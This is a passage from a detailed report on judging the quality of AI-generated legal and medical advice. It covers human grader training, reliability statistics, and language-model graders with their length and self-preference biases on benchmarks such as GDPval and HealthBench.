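Results differ between studies, partly because checklists vary so much. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist had poor reliability and correlated at only 0.19 with the overall rating of the same 144 performances. But in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 doctors performing heart scans, the checklist was more reliable than the overall rating. Examiners in that study gave each checklist item a mark out of five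 instead of a tick. The overall rating was quicker, but only the checklist let the doctors see which parts of the scan they had done badly.

These examiners were experts watching people work with their hands, so the figures may not carry over to written advice. Ratings can also be consistent for the wrong reason. AI systems write fluently about almost anything, and a grader impressed by fluent prose will give high ratings from case to case whether or not the advice is right. Even so, the medical results are a good argument for adding an experienced adviser's overall rating to a rubric, especially as it takes little extra work once the adviser has read the answer.

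### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test that grades professional work by comparison. It collected 1,320 tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law and nursing. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the work of AI systems and of a human professional without being told which was which. The grading was not fully blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

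The experts spent over an hour on each comparison on average, compared with about two minutes in JudgmentBench. Some of that time went to opening spreadsheets and slides, but the average suggests how long a careful comparison can take. Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. That figure gives half credit when only one expert calls a tie, and two people choosing by coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

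Including a human professional's work gives the results a fixed reference point that a ranking of AI systems lacks. In the original test, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These percentages count ties as successes, but the public leaderboard also reports wins alone, according to the research group Epoch AI. A buyer should look at both, because a system that tied every time would score 100% on one measure and zero on the other.

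For newer models, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's tasks but gives each model an Elo rating from blind comparisons. Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry strengths on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, and each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so it is unclear which of the three is best. The benchmark fixes another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 should beat that model about 82% of the time, but a buyer can't learn from its rating how it compares with a human professional.

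GDPval is also easier than advising the public in one important way, because its prompts normally contain everything the system needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

### Why the best answer may still be unsafe

The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices only from the differences between systems' strengths, so raising or lowering every strength θ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. If every system's advice became equally worse, the ranking and the gaps between the ratings could stay the same.

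The same problem arises with the man's three answers. Without Answer B, Answer A would have come first, with two-thirds of the advisers preferring it to Answer C, even though Answer A doesn't mention the hearing.

Comparing a system with a human professional helps only partly, since the professional's work may be poor too. A high win rate, like a high average score, can also hide rare disasters. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost. The experts judged about 29% of the losing pieces unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. These catastrophic failures come to fewer than 2% of all tasks, but nobody checked the winning pieces.

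A simple remedy is to ask the grader, after each choice, whether the client could safely act on each of the two answers, including the winner. The grader must answer yes or no for each. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule in a legal test it runs with Harvey, where work that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication.

Monitoring needs a fixed standard too. If a system's rating rises from one year to the next, its advice may have improved, or weaker rivals may have joined the comparison. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by keeping some old answers and comparing each new version's answers with them, as long as the law hasn't changed. Once new versions win nearly every time, the old answers are too weak to measure further progress, and the evaluator has to add stronger ones.

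| Purpose | Main form of judgement | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking two systems | Choices between answers of similar length, with several experts per pair | A yes-or-no safety verdict on both answers |
| Certifying a minimum standard | An overall rating against a written description of a pass | A critical-failure rule, and enough cases to find rare failures |
| Finding what to fix | Points per criterion | The grader's comments on anything the criteria missed |
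| Monitoring over time | Points per criterion and the critical-failure rate, with the same rubric and the same kinds of case | Comparisons with a fixed set of older answers |

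## Choosing, training and checking human graders

Whichever form of judgement an evaluator chooses, graders have to notice when an answer leaves out something important, such as the date of a hearing. Experience helps, but it does not make graders agree. Doctors have reviewed one another's patient records for decades, yet two qualified reviewers who read the same record often disagree about how good the care was. Evaluators therefore need to train graders together, however well qualified they are, and keep measuring how closely their marks agree.

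### Who can judge what

For the legal aid pilot of 1997 to 1999, researchers chose seven peer reviewers from 170 applicants. According to *Contesting Professionalism*, applicants completed a written exercise that tested their suitability, and the researchers interviewed a shortlist. They looked for people who had worked in both private practice and advice agencies, because the reviewers would mark files from both. An evaluator of AI advice could similarly give applicants a few answers with known faults, such as a missing court date or an out-of-date threshold, and appoint only those who find them.

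All seven reviewers were solicitors because, the researchers said, only solicitors had standard training and accreditation that could be used to assess an applicant's expertise. The choice of reviewers worried the bodies that represented solicitors and advice agencies. The agencies had good reason to be wary of an all-solicitor panel, because their advisers worked differently. If a client brought in a court summons for one debt, a solicitor was more likely to advise on that debt alone, while an agency might go through all the client's debts and negotiate with several creditors. A solicitor could easily see the agency's approach as slow and unfocused.

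The reviewers rated 41% of the agencies' files above threshold competence, against 24% of the solicitors' files. Any bias towards their own profession was too small to hide the agencies' lead. But if the solicitors had come out ahead, nobody could have ruled out bias as the reason. A panel that includes experienced non-lawyer advisers avoids this doubt.

Graders on mixed panels may differ in reliability and disagree about overall quality, though. At nine English hospitals, doctors, nurses and audit staff without clinical training reviewed patient records. Each reviewer gave the care an overall rating and then checked it against more than 30 criteria. The criteria scores had a reliability of 0.88 for doctors and 0.61 for audit staff, where 1 is perfect. On the overall ratings, reviewers within each group agreed moderately well, at about 0.5, but agreement between groups was poor or non-existent.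 *Peer review organizations may need to reconsider*, from the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), reports that nurses and doctors who read the same records agreed about quality only a little better than chance.

So people without specialist training can apply specific criteria fairly consistently, but averaging their overall ratings with those of specialists mixes different standards. It is better to ask each grader only what they are equipped to judge:

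| Grader | Can judge | Less able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, such as a housing solicitor | Whether the law is right, whether anything vital is missing, critical failures, the overall rating | Whether an ordinary client would understand the advice |
| General practitioner | Whether the steps are sensible, and whether the client needs a specialist | Recent changes in the law and rare defences |
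| Experienced non-lawyer adviser | Budgets, benefits, what creditors accept in practice | Court tactics, unless they do that work |
| Trained non-specialist | Specific criteria, such as whether the answer mentions the hearing | Overall quality |
| Client or simulated client | Whether the advice was clear, and what they would do next | Whether the advice was correct |

Specialists also need to be up to date. The Scottish Legal Aid Board reviews advice agencies using people with current experience of the topic (housing, benefits or debt). A solicitor who stopped doing housing work in 2025 might still apply the old two-month threshold to every private tenant.

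### Training on shared files

The pilot's reviewers trained for two full days, and specialist practitioners from both sectors took part. The reviewers practised on anonymised files, first marking together and then independently. Independent marking is essential because two people marking together may seem to agree when one is just following the other.

It is hard to show that training improves agreement. In Germany, doctors review the medical reports that help decide whether someone can claim a disability pension. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2018) tested a three-day course for these reviewers, with a detailed manual and practice in small groups. Afterwards, 26 new reviewers independently marked three reports green, yellow or red, according to whether the reasoning was coherent. Pairs of reviewers agreed 60% of the time, with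 a kappa of 0.39. An earlier group, who had taken a less structured two-day course, agreed 40% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12.

The longer course may not explain the higher agreement, because the two groups marked different reports. Within the group that took the longer course, agreement ranged from 79% on one report to 42% on another. That range is nearly twice the gap between the groups, so this group may just have had easier reports. With only three reports per group, the gap was not statistically significant.

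The German reviewers were more confident than their agreement justified, rating their confidence in applying the green-yellow-red criterion at 76 out of 100 on average. An evaluator should check whether graders are ready by having each trainee mark a fresh set of answers alone, rather than relying on their confidence. To find out whether the training helped, the evaluator can prepare two sets of answers. Half the trainees mark set A before the course and set B after it, and the other half do the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for an effect of the training.

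### Calibration meetings

In a calibration meeting, graders compare their marks for the same work and agree how to apply the criteria. The Money and Pensions Service's *Calibration Guidance* (2022) sets out a procedure for debt advice. Before the meeting, a manager at the Service compares the advice organisation's scores for its own cases with the independent assessor's and picks cases where they differ. These include small differences that matter, such as when only one side thinks the client lost money. Everyone then reads the cases alongside the latest guidance. At the meeting, the two sides explain their verdicts and a technical specialist explains how to score each case. Someone records the agreed interpretation for later use.

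The Service accepted a difference of up to 5% between the two overall scores, although its managers could still take up a case because of the standard involved or the effect on the client. On a checklist of 25 standards, each is worth four percentage points, so the totals can differ by one standard. But assessors can reach the same total for different reasons, for example if one fails an adviser only for inaccuracy and the other only for not mentioning a website. Evaluators should therefore compare verdicts criterion by criterion and tolerate no disagreement about critical failures. They should also review a few cases on which everyone agreed, in case everyone missed the same thing.

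Meetings are a good way to find unclear wording. By August 2023, disputes at meetings and in appeals had led the Money and Pensions Service to draft a toolkit that defined the subjective terms in its standards. The Service's *Advice Assessor Toolkit Testing* (2023) defines "sufficient" advice as enough for the client to make informed decisions and understand the next steps, but assessors can still disagree about what is "enough". The list that follows the definition is more useful. It covers the consequences of not paying, what happens next, and any court action or emergency. The Service expected the toolkit to reduce the differences between assessors but not to remove them. It planned to test the toolkit by having assessors use it for every case in September 2023, so no cases from that month would be marked without it for comparison.

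Discussion can also produce agreement that doesn't extend beyond the people who took part. In one study, 13 doctors reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients who had suffered severe adverse events. They rated each record alone, discussed it with a partner, and then rated it again. For overall quality of care, reliability rose from 0.35 to 0.58 between partners, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between doctors from different pairs. Partners agreed more closely than other doctors even before they discussed a record, presumably because they had learned each other's habits.

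An evaluator should collect every mark before the discussion starts and use only those marks to measure agreement. Changing grader pairs often and sending each written ruling to the whole panel also helps. A discussion has worked if graders from different groups agree more closely on new answers afterwards.

### Double marking in Scotland

Some graders are consistently stricter than others, even after training. Kravitz et al. (2010) found that differences between referees at a medical journal accounted for 23% of the variation in recommendations, compared with 17% for differences between manuscripts.

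Scotland's first review of civil legal aid work, which began in July 2004 and ended in late 2006, covered 7,122 files. The reviewers were practising solicitors who had trained in pairs on anonymised files, and they had feedback sessions every six months. On average, a reviewer failed 9.7% of the files they read. Sherr and Paterson report how many reviewers were close to the group's average rate of fails and of distinctions, which are marks above a bare pass:

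| | After six months (17 reviewers) | Whole cycle (16 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Fail rate within 4 points of the average | 8 | 14 |
| Fail rate within 2.5 points | 2 | 8 |
| Distinction rate within 4 points | 4 | 12 |
| Distinction rate within 2.5 points | 1 | 9 |

Sherr and Paterson attribute the narrowing to the reviewers' growing familiarity with the procedure and with each other's marking. Part of it is due to larger samples, since a reviewer who has read only 80 files can easily be 4 points from the average by chance. If all 17 reviewers had been equally strict and had read 80 files each in the first six months, about 13 would have been within 4 points of the average, but only 8 were. Over the whole cycle they read about 420 files each, and chance alone would have left about 15 of the 16 within 2.5 points, but only 8 were. So the reviewers differed in strictness at the start, and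 some still did at the end. These estimates treat the files as independent, but files from the same solicitor tend to be alike, so chance may explain a little more of the spread.

The files that two reviewers marked support this reading. Reviewers who gave more distinctions than average also tended to give the higher of the two marks, so they had not merely received better files. In a preliminary analysis, the two reviewers gave the same overall mark in two-thirds of cases, and in "over 85 percent" they agreed on whether the file should pass.

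Double marking can also reveal why graders differ. Reviewers training in pairs for Scotland's nine-month criminal pilot had reached a high degree of consensus, but the two who marked the pilot's files later disagreed. Their marks for the same files showed that they treated omissions differently. When a file contained nothing about a point, one reviewer always entered a C, for "cannot assess". The other gave a 2, for meeting requirements, unless something suggested that the solicitor had missed the point or that the case depended on it. One of them also passed minimally adequate work, while the other expected more.

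The reviewers chose the lower pass mark. They also chose the more relaxed approach to omissions, because criminal solicitors tend to write less down. They then marked more files and agreed closely. Civil reviewers faced the same question and decided normally to enter a C for an omission. Either rule can work, but everyone on a panel has to follow the same one. Graders of AI advice will need a similar rule for an answer that never asks the man with mortgage arrears whether any of his debts are joint, when nothing he has said suggests they are.

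The choice of files for double marking also affects which errors are caught. When the Scottish Legal Aid Board reviews advice agencies, a second reviewer marks the files only if the first mark was above 50% but below the 75% pass mark. This protects agencies from a harsh first reviewer but not clients from a lenient one. Appeals have a similar effect. By December 2006, legal aid providers in England and Wales had challenged 86 draft ratings, of which 15 were raised and none were lowered.

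To measure agreement, an evaluator should pick the files for double marking at random. The 1997 to 1999 pilot double-marked about a quarter of its files, and the Scottish criminal scheme planned to do the same. Extra second marks for borderline answers and suspected critical failures are also useful, but the evaluator should leave them out of the agreement figures.

### Why 85% agreement may be poor

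Agreement of 85% sounds high, but two people who fail few files will agree most of the time even if they mark at random. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two markers each fail 9.7% of files, the average in Scotland. If they chose the files to fail at random, they would both fail 0.097 × 0.097, or about 1%, and both pass 0.903 × 0.903, or 81.5%. They would therefore agree on 82.5% of files by chance. If they agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.825) ÷ (1 − 0.825), or about 0.14. If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.43.

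Each marker fails about ten out of 100 files. If two markers agree on 85% of the files, they both fail only about two of the same files, compared with about five at 90% agreement.

The true kappa for Scotland could be much higher than 0.14. Sherr and Paterson say agreement was "over" 85%, and they don't give the fail rate for the double-marked files. If those files were weaker than usual and each marker failed 20% of them, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.53. The published figures are compatible with either value, so they don't show whether the reviewers could reliably identify a bad file.

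Kappa can also fall when bad answers are rare, even if the graders are just as good. Suppose two graders each catch 80% of bad answers and wrongly fail 5% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Share of answers that are bad | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.33 |

Agreement rises because most answers are now easy passes, while kappa falls because false alarms make up a larger share of the failures. That larger share is a problem for anyone who relies on the failures, but evaluators still should not compare kappas from two tests with very different failure rates. A report is more informative if it gives the observed agreement, each grader's fail rate and the number of answers that both graders failed, as well as kappa.

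Small samples make kappa imprecise. With 100 double-marked files and the Scottish fail rate, a kappa of 0.14 has a margin of error of about 0.4. One solution is to have both graders mark an extra set of answers that includes many known failures, and to report those results separately.

### Near misses and real differences

Ordinary kappa treats ratings of 2 and 3 as complete disagreement, just like ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In its simplest form, it divides the average gap between two graders' ratings by the average gap expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. If the ratings differ by 0.4 of a level on average, and shuffling them at random would give an average gap of 1.0, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.0, or 0.6. This still treats every one-level gap alike, even though only one separates a pass from a fail, so evaluators should also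 report agreement on whether answers pass.

The intraclass correlation is more useful for marks out of 100. It is the share of the variance in marks that comes from real differences in quality between the answers. If 100 of the variance comes from those differences, 25 from graders' severity and 75 from everything else, the intraclass correlation is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.50. If every grader marks every system, severity affects all the systems equally and doesn't change their ranking, so the figure for ranking leaves it out and is 100 ÷ 175, or 0.57. The figure for pass-or-fail decisions has to include severity, because a strict grader may fail an answer that a lenient one would pass.

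Reliability depends on the answers being graded as well as on the graders. If all the answers are about equally good, even careful graders will have a low intraclass correlation, because there is little real difference to detect. Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling Quality of Care*, had 12 reviewers assess the records of 70 American patients. A single review had a reliability of 0.46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, where the evidence on treatment is good. For lung disease and a group of acute conditions, where the evidence is weaker, it was only 0.16 to 0.26. The reviewers were no less erratic with diabetes and high blood pressure, but they could tell good care from bad more easily. Graders of advice may well show the same pattern, agreeing more about the deadline on a notice than about how to negotiate with a creditor.

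Reviewers of hospital care have often done worse than this. Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, had 79 senior doctors review 4,000 patient records from 20 English hospital trusts, with a second doctor reviewing 800 of them. Agreement on overall quality, rated on a five-point scale, was low (weighted kappa 0.105). The reviewers had just half a day's training. They also judged that care had completely or substantially met best practice for four in five patients, so there were few bad records to distinguish.

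Across 26 papers on reviews of patient records, average agreement between reviewers (kappa) ranged from 0.32 to 0.70 depending on the type of review, and was higher when reviewers used explicit criteria. These figures may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish high agreement than low.

### What more graders add

Averaging several graders' marks cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of *k* graders from the reliability *r* of one:

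reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Here it is applied to the figures from Hofer and colleagues:

| Reliability of one grader | Two graders | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

If a single grader has a reliability of 0.46, the average score of five graders has a reliability above 0.80. Reaching 0.80 takes 21 graders if each has a reliability of 0.16, and an evaluator would then do better to improve the criteria and the training. The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If all five graders learned the same outdated rule on the same course, averaging their scores will not remove the resulting error.

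The formula also assumes that every mark measures the same thing. Bion and colleagues used it to estimate that an average over 50 records from one hospital trust would have a reliability of 0.854, up from 0.105 for one record. That would be right if 50 doctors had marked the same record. But the 50 records describe different patients, some of whom received better care than others, so 0.854 probably overstates how reliably the averages distinguish one trust from another. For the same reason, averaging the marks for 50 answers from an AI system does not guarantee a reliable comparison with another system, especially if the two are nearly equal.

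When estimating a system's average, it usually helps more to mark a new answer than to re-mark an old one. With the variances above and many graders sharing the work, marking 100 answers once gives a standard error of 1.4, while marking 50 answers twice gives 1.7. It therefore makes sense to mark only a sample twice, unless a decision depends on one particular answer, for example on whether it contains a critical failure.

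### What graders should not know

Graders who know how a case ended tend to judge the advice by its result. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthesiologists descriptions of 21 cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

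A newer experiment with 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors had a similar result. The supervisors read descriptions of trainees' diagnostic decisions that differed only in a final sentence about what happened to the patient. According to *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, they rated the decisions 6.26 out of 10 on average when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or less meant insufficient performance.

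Telling graders to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people who were asked said they should not consider the outcome, but they did so anyway. Hiding the outcome from graders is safer, and PSNet, the US government's patient safety site, recommends this for reviews of diagnostic mistakes.

Suppose an answer mentions the man's hearing briefly in its last paragraph. A grader who knows that he lost his house may think the warning was badly buried, while one who knows that he kept it may think the same warning was adequate. Graders can also guess the outcome from how the cases were collected. If all the cases came from complaints, graders will assume that things went badly, so the evaluator should mix in ordinary cases. Hiding the outcomes also matters to anyone who later wants to test whether the marks predict them, because graders who knew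 the outcomes would give marks that matched them partly for that reason.

The name of the AI system can influence graders in the same way. The researchers in the legal aid pilot could not hide who had written a file, because that meant removing identifying details from letters and other documents in many files. Hiding the source is much easier with AI transcripts. Software can remove the system's name, standard closing lines and links to the developer's pages, then give each answer a random code and the same plain layout. Someone should still read the results, because a system may mention its developer halfway through an answer.

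The evaluator should leave even distinctive wording alone, since rewriting it could change the advice. Layout is harder, because a heading may be the reason the man notices the hearing. Graders can first mark the content in plain text, then see the original layout and mark only how easy the advice is to follow.

To check whether this worked, the evaluator can ask graders to guess which system wrote each answer after marking it. If four systems wrote equal numbers of answers, random guesses would be right 25% of the time, so more than about 34 correct guesses in 100 would suggest that graders can recognise the systems. Each grader should also mark a random share of every system's answers. If a reviewer who fails 15% of answers marks all of one system's work, and a reviewer who fails 5% marks all of another's, two equally good systems will appear to be ten percentage points apart.

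### When graders disagree for good reason

Suppose an answer tells the man with mortgage arrears to offer his card companies small monthly payments, and one debt adviser passes it while another fails it. The evaluator needs to read their reasons before deciding what to do about the disagreement.

| What the reasons show | What to do |
|---|---|
| One adviser overlooked part of the answer | Correct the mark, but keep the original for measuring agreement |
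| They interpret a criterion differently | Write a ruling and re-mark every answer it affects |
| One is stricter about everything | Go back over the description of a pass with both of them, using shared examples |
| They know different local practices | Ask someone who works where the client lives |
| They favour different courses that are both defensible | Record both views |

When practitioners tested Scotland's criteria for reviewing criminal cases, most of their significant disagreements arose because the reviewer and the solicitor who had handled the case differed in knowledge and local legal culture. Reviewers of civil cases found no such local differences. So even in a small country, graders may need local knowledge in one field but not in another.

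To identify a real difference of opinion, the evaluator can ask each adviser separately whether a competent colleague could have given the advice the other prefers. If both say yes, the answer should not lose marks for choosing either option, although it may lose some for not explaining the other. If either says no, the evaluator should check the law and ask another specialist, without revealing how the first two voted. An adviser who thinks a client can safely skip his hearing, for example, is wrong, and the evaluator should not record that opinion as an alternative view.

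Averaging scores can hide real disagreement. If one adviser gives an answer 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the mean is 3, which neither would defend. It is more honest to report that the panel was split and why. If advisers keep disagreeing about the same question, such as when to recommend insolvency, the evaluator should rewrite the criterion to award points for explaining the choice to the client, whichever option the answer recommends.

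## Using a language model as the grader

Most large tests of AI advice use a language model as the grader because they need more verdicts than experts can give. Running the same model several times mostly repeats its errors instead of cancelling them out, so before trusting its scores, an evaluator has to compare its verdicts with experts' to find out what errors it makes.

### What the grader sees and returns

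In the mortgage arrears example, the man's message mentions a hearing on 14 May. To mark an answer, software sends the grading model his message, the answer and a criterion, such as "mentions the hearing on 14 May". The model returns "met" or "not met", usually with a short explanation. Ordinary code then looks up the points for each criterion and calculates the total, so the model does no arithmetic and doesn't need the point values.

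Some evaluators send the grader one criterion at a time, as Chen and colleagues did for LexRubric. Others send the whole list at once, which is cheaper because the conversation is sent only once. Pombal, Rei and Martins compared the two methods in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using instructions that a program could check, such as "no commas". Models favoured their own answers slightly more when they marked one criterion at a time. The difference is too small to decide between the methods, so an evaluator should try both on answers that experts have already marked.

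### What 20,000 criteria cost to mark

Lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.7 minutes to score an answer against a rubric. At that speed, marking one system's answers once would take 86 hours on a benchmark with 1,100 answers and 20,000 criteria, about the size of PRBench. *JudgmentBench* valued some lawyers' time at $125 an hour and others' at $1,000.

If a model grades each criterion in a separate call, with 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 150 of output per call, the total is 50 million input tokens and 3 million output tokens. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives prices per million tokens of $3 for input and $15 for output with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and $0.15 and $0.60 with GPT-4o-mini.

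| Grader | One system, marked once | 20 systems, three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at $1,000 an hour | $86,000 | $5.2 million |
| Lawyers at $125 an hour | $10,800 | $646,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $195 | $11,700 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $9 | $560 |

Sending all of an answer's criteria together would cut the cost from $195 to roughly $56. Using a model also makes it practical to regrade every answer whenever someone corrects a criterion.

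### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench, the first large test of this kind, in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 medical scenarios, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each scenario is a conversation that ends with a message from the user, and the system under test writes the next reply. The conversations contain no details of real patients.

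The doctors wrote about ten criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all. Each criterion has positive or negative points and belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. PRBench later copied the scoring formula.

OpenAI also reports two narrower scores. HealthBench Hard uses 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. These are some of the scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5:

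| System | All criteria | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o looks poor or nearly safe depending on which of the doctors' criteria the evaluator counts.

The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. To check it, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on whether answers met the consensus criteria. *MeditronFO*, a 2026 project on medical language models, reused this set and reports that it contains 29,511 judgements on 3,671 conversations, with two to five physicians labelling each conversation. Because several physicians judged the same answers, OpenAI could compare how closely the grader agreed with physicians to how closely physicians agreed with one another.

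The usual measure for this is macro F1. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent for "not met", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that three newer models scored 0.79 to 0.81 against human experts. They place these scores within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and PRBench.

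OpenAI's check covered only the consensus criteria, and a grader that applies those well may still misapply the criteria doctors wrote for single cases. *MeditronFO* gives reason to worry about this. It replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B as the grader and re-tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored higher at its lowest reasoning setting than OpenAI had reported for its highest. The gap between the two graders also differed by type of criterion, so no single correction could remove it. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, even on the same benchmark.

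The rubrics have faults too. For *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), Japanese physicians adapted 79 of the conversations for use in Japan, and more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original rubrics. One criterion took off 8 points for good first-aid advice, and one case both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medicine.

### Successors and results in 2026

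HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask about their work. Unlike the original, it adjusts each score for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

The maximum score here is 1, so every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 lowers the score by about 3 points out of 100. In the same report, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 after adjustment, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.8 and KMed-31B scored 43.1, all without extended reasoning.

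*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. It gives no credit to answers scoring below a threshold set with physicians' help. It uses two graders, one of them a small model that physicians helped train.

An evaluator shouldn't assume that the strongest adviser is also the strongest grader. On the Japanese test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first of 18 systems in November 2026 with 63%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 61% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 57%. Hisada and colleagues chose their grader by trying nine configurations on 997 verdicts that physicians had settled between them. The best was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with reasoning switched off. It scored 0.851 on a measure similar to macro F1 and did worse with reasoning on. GPT-6.1 Sol came last at 0.795.

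All nine beat the physicians, who agreed with one another at a rate of 0.756. That comparison favors the models, because they were scored against the settled verdicts, while each physician was scored against one fallible colleague. If two physicians are each right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². An agreement rate of 0.756 gives *a* ≈ 0.86. A typical physician would therefore have done about as well against the settled verdicts as the best model did, or a little worse if physicians tend to make the same mistakes.

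### Length, family, order and confidence

A grader may favour long answers, which already have an advantage under most rubrics. On HealthBench Professional, the length adjustment took 7 points from KMed-31B, whose answers averaged about 4,400 characters, and 3 from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers averaged 3,100. *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses a steeper penalty on HealthBench Hard, where KMed-31B lost 16 points and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were under 2,000 characters, gained 2. A fixed penalty is crude because it deducts as many points for a necessary warning as for padding of the same length.

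Models also tend to favour their own answers. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models answer and grade the same questions, then compared how often each model passed answers that should have failed when they were its own and when they came from unrelated models. On programming problems, where automatic tests check the answers, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own work as that of unrelated models, although it rarely made mistakes overall. On HealthBench the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which means Llama was less likely to wrongly pass its own answers.

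Graders' bias toward themselves and related models distorted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, enough to change its rank among models with similar scores. These figures are probably too low, because they were measured against a majority vote of models that shared some of the same bias. The bias was worst on criteria with negative points, and on subjects such as communication and emergency referrals. It was far stronger when graders chose between two answers than when they applied criteria.

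A majority vote of graders from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it. The simplest precaution is to choose a grader from a family that isn't in the test, but Hisada and colleagues used a Qwen grader that was also one of the 18 systems tested. They re-marked the answers of nine systems with a Gemini model, which agreed with 86% of the verdicts and led to the same conclusions.

Grading one answer at a time avoids bias toward whichever answer comes first. When a model compares two answers, the evaluator should run each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Pombal and colleagues did this and recorded a tie whenever the two runs produced different winners. The share of pairs with different winners is worth publishing because it directly measures the bias.

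Confident wording needs a similar test. An evaluator can add phrases such as "you can rely on this" to 50 answers, without changing the advice, and see whether the scores rise. Polish is weak evidence of substance. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), models met 87.5% to 100% of the criteria on format and style but only 28.5% to 44.8% of those on reasoning and safety.

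### Missing content and local rules

The hardest part of the grader's job is detecting what an answer leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a grader marked a criterion as met but three stronger models all judged it unmet, and sorted these errors into three kinds. The examples are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Names a way of dealing with the card debts and a drawback of it | Names one, with no drawback |
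| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Tells him to attend the hearing | "Court hearings are important" |
| Accepts the right general topic | 29.4% | Mentions the hearing on 14 May | "Check your post for court dates" |

In each example, the man could lose his house because of advice that the grader had passed. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Splitting criteria into single requirements should reduce the first kind of error. Telling the grader to quote the words that meet the criterion, and to answer "not met" if it can't, may reduce the second kind.

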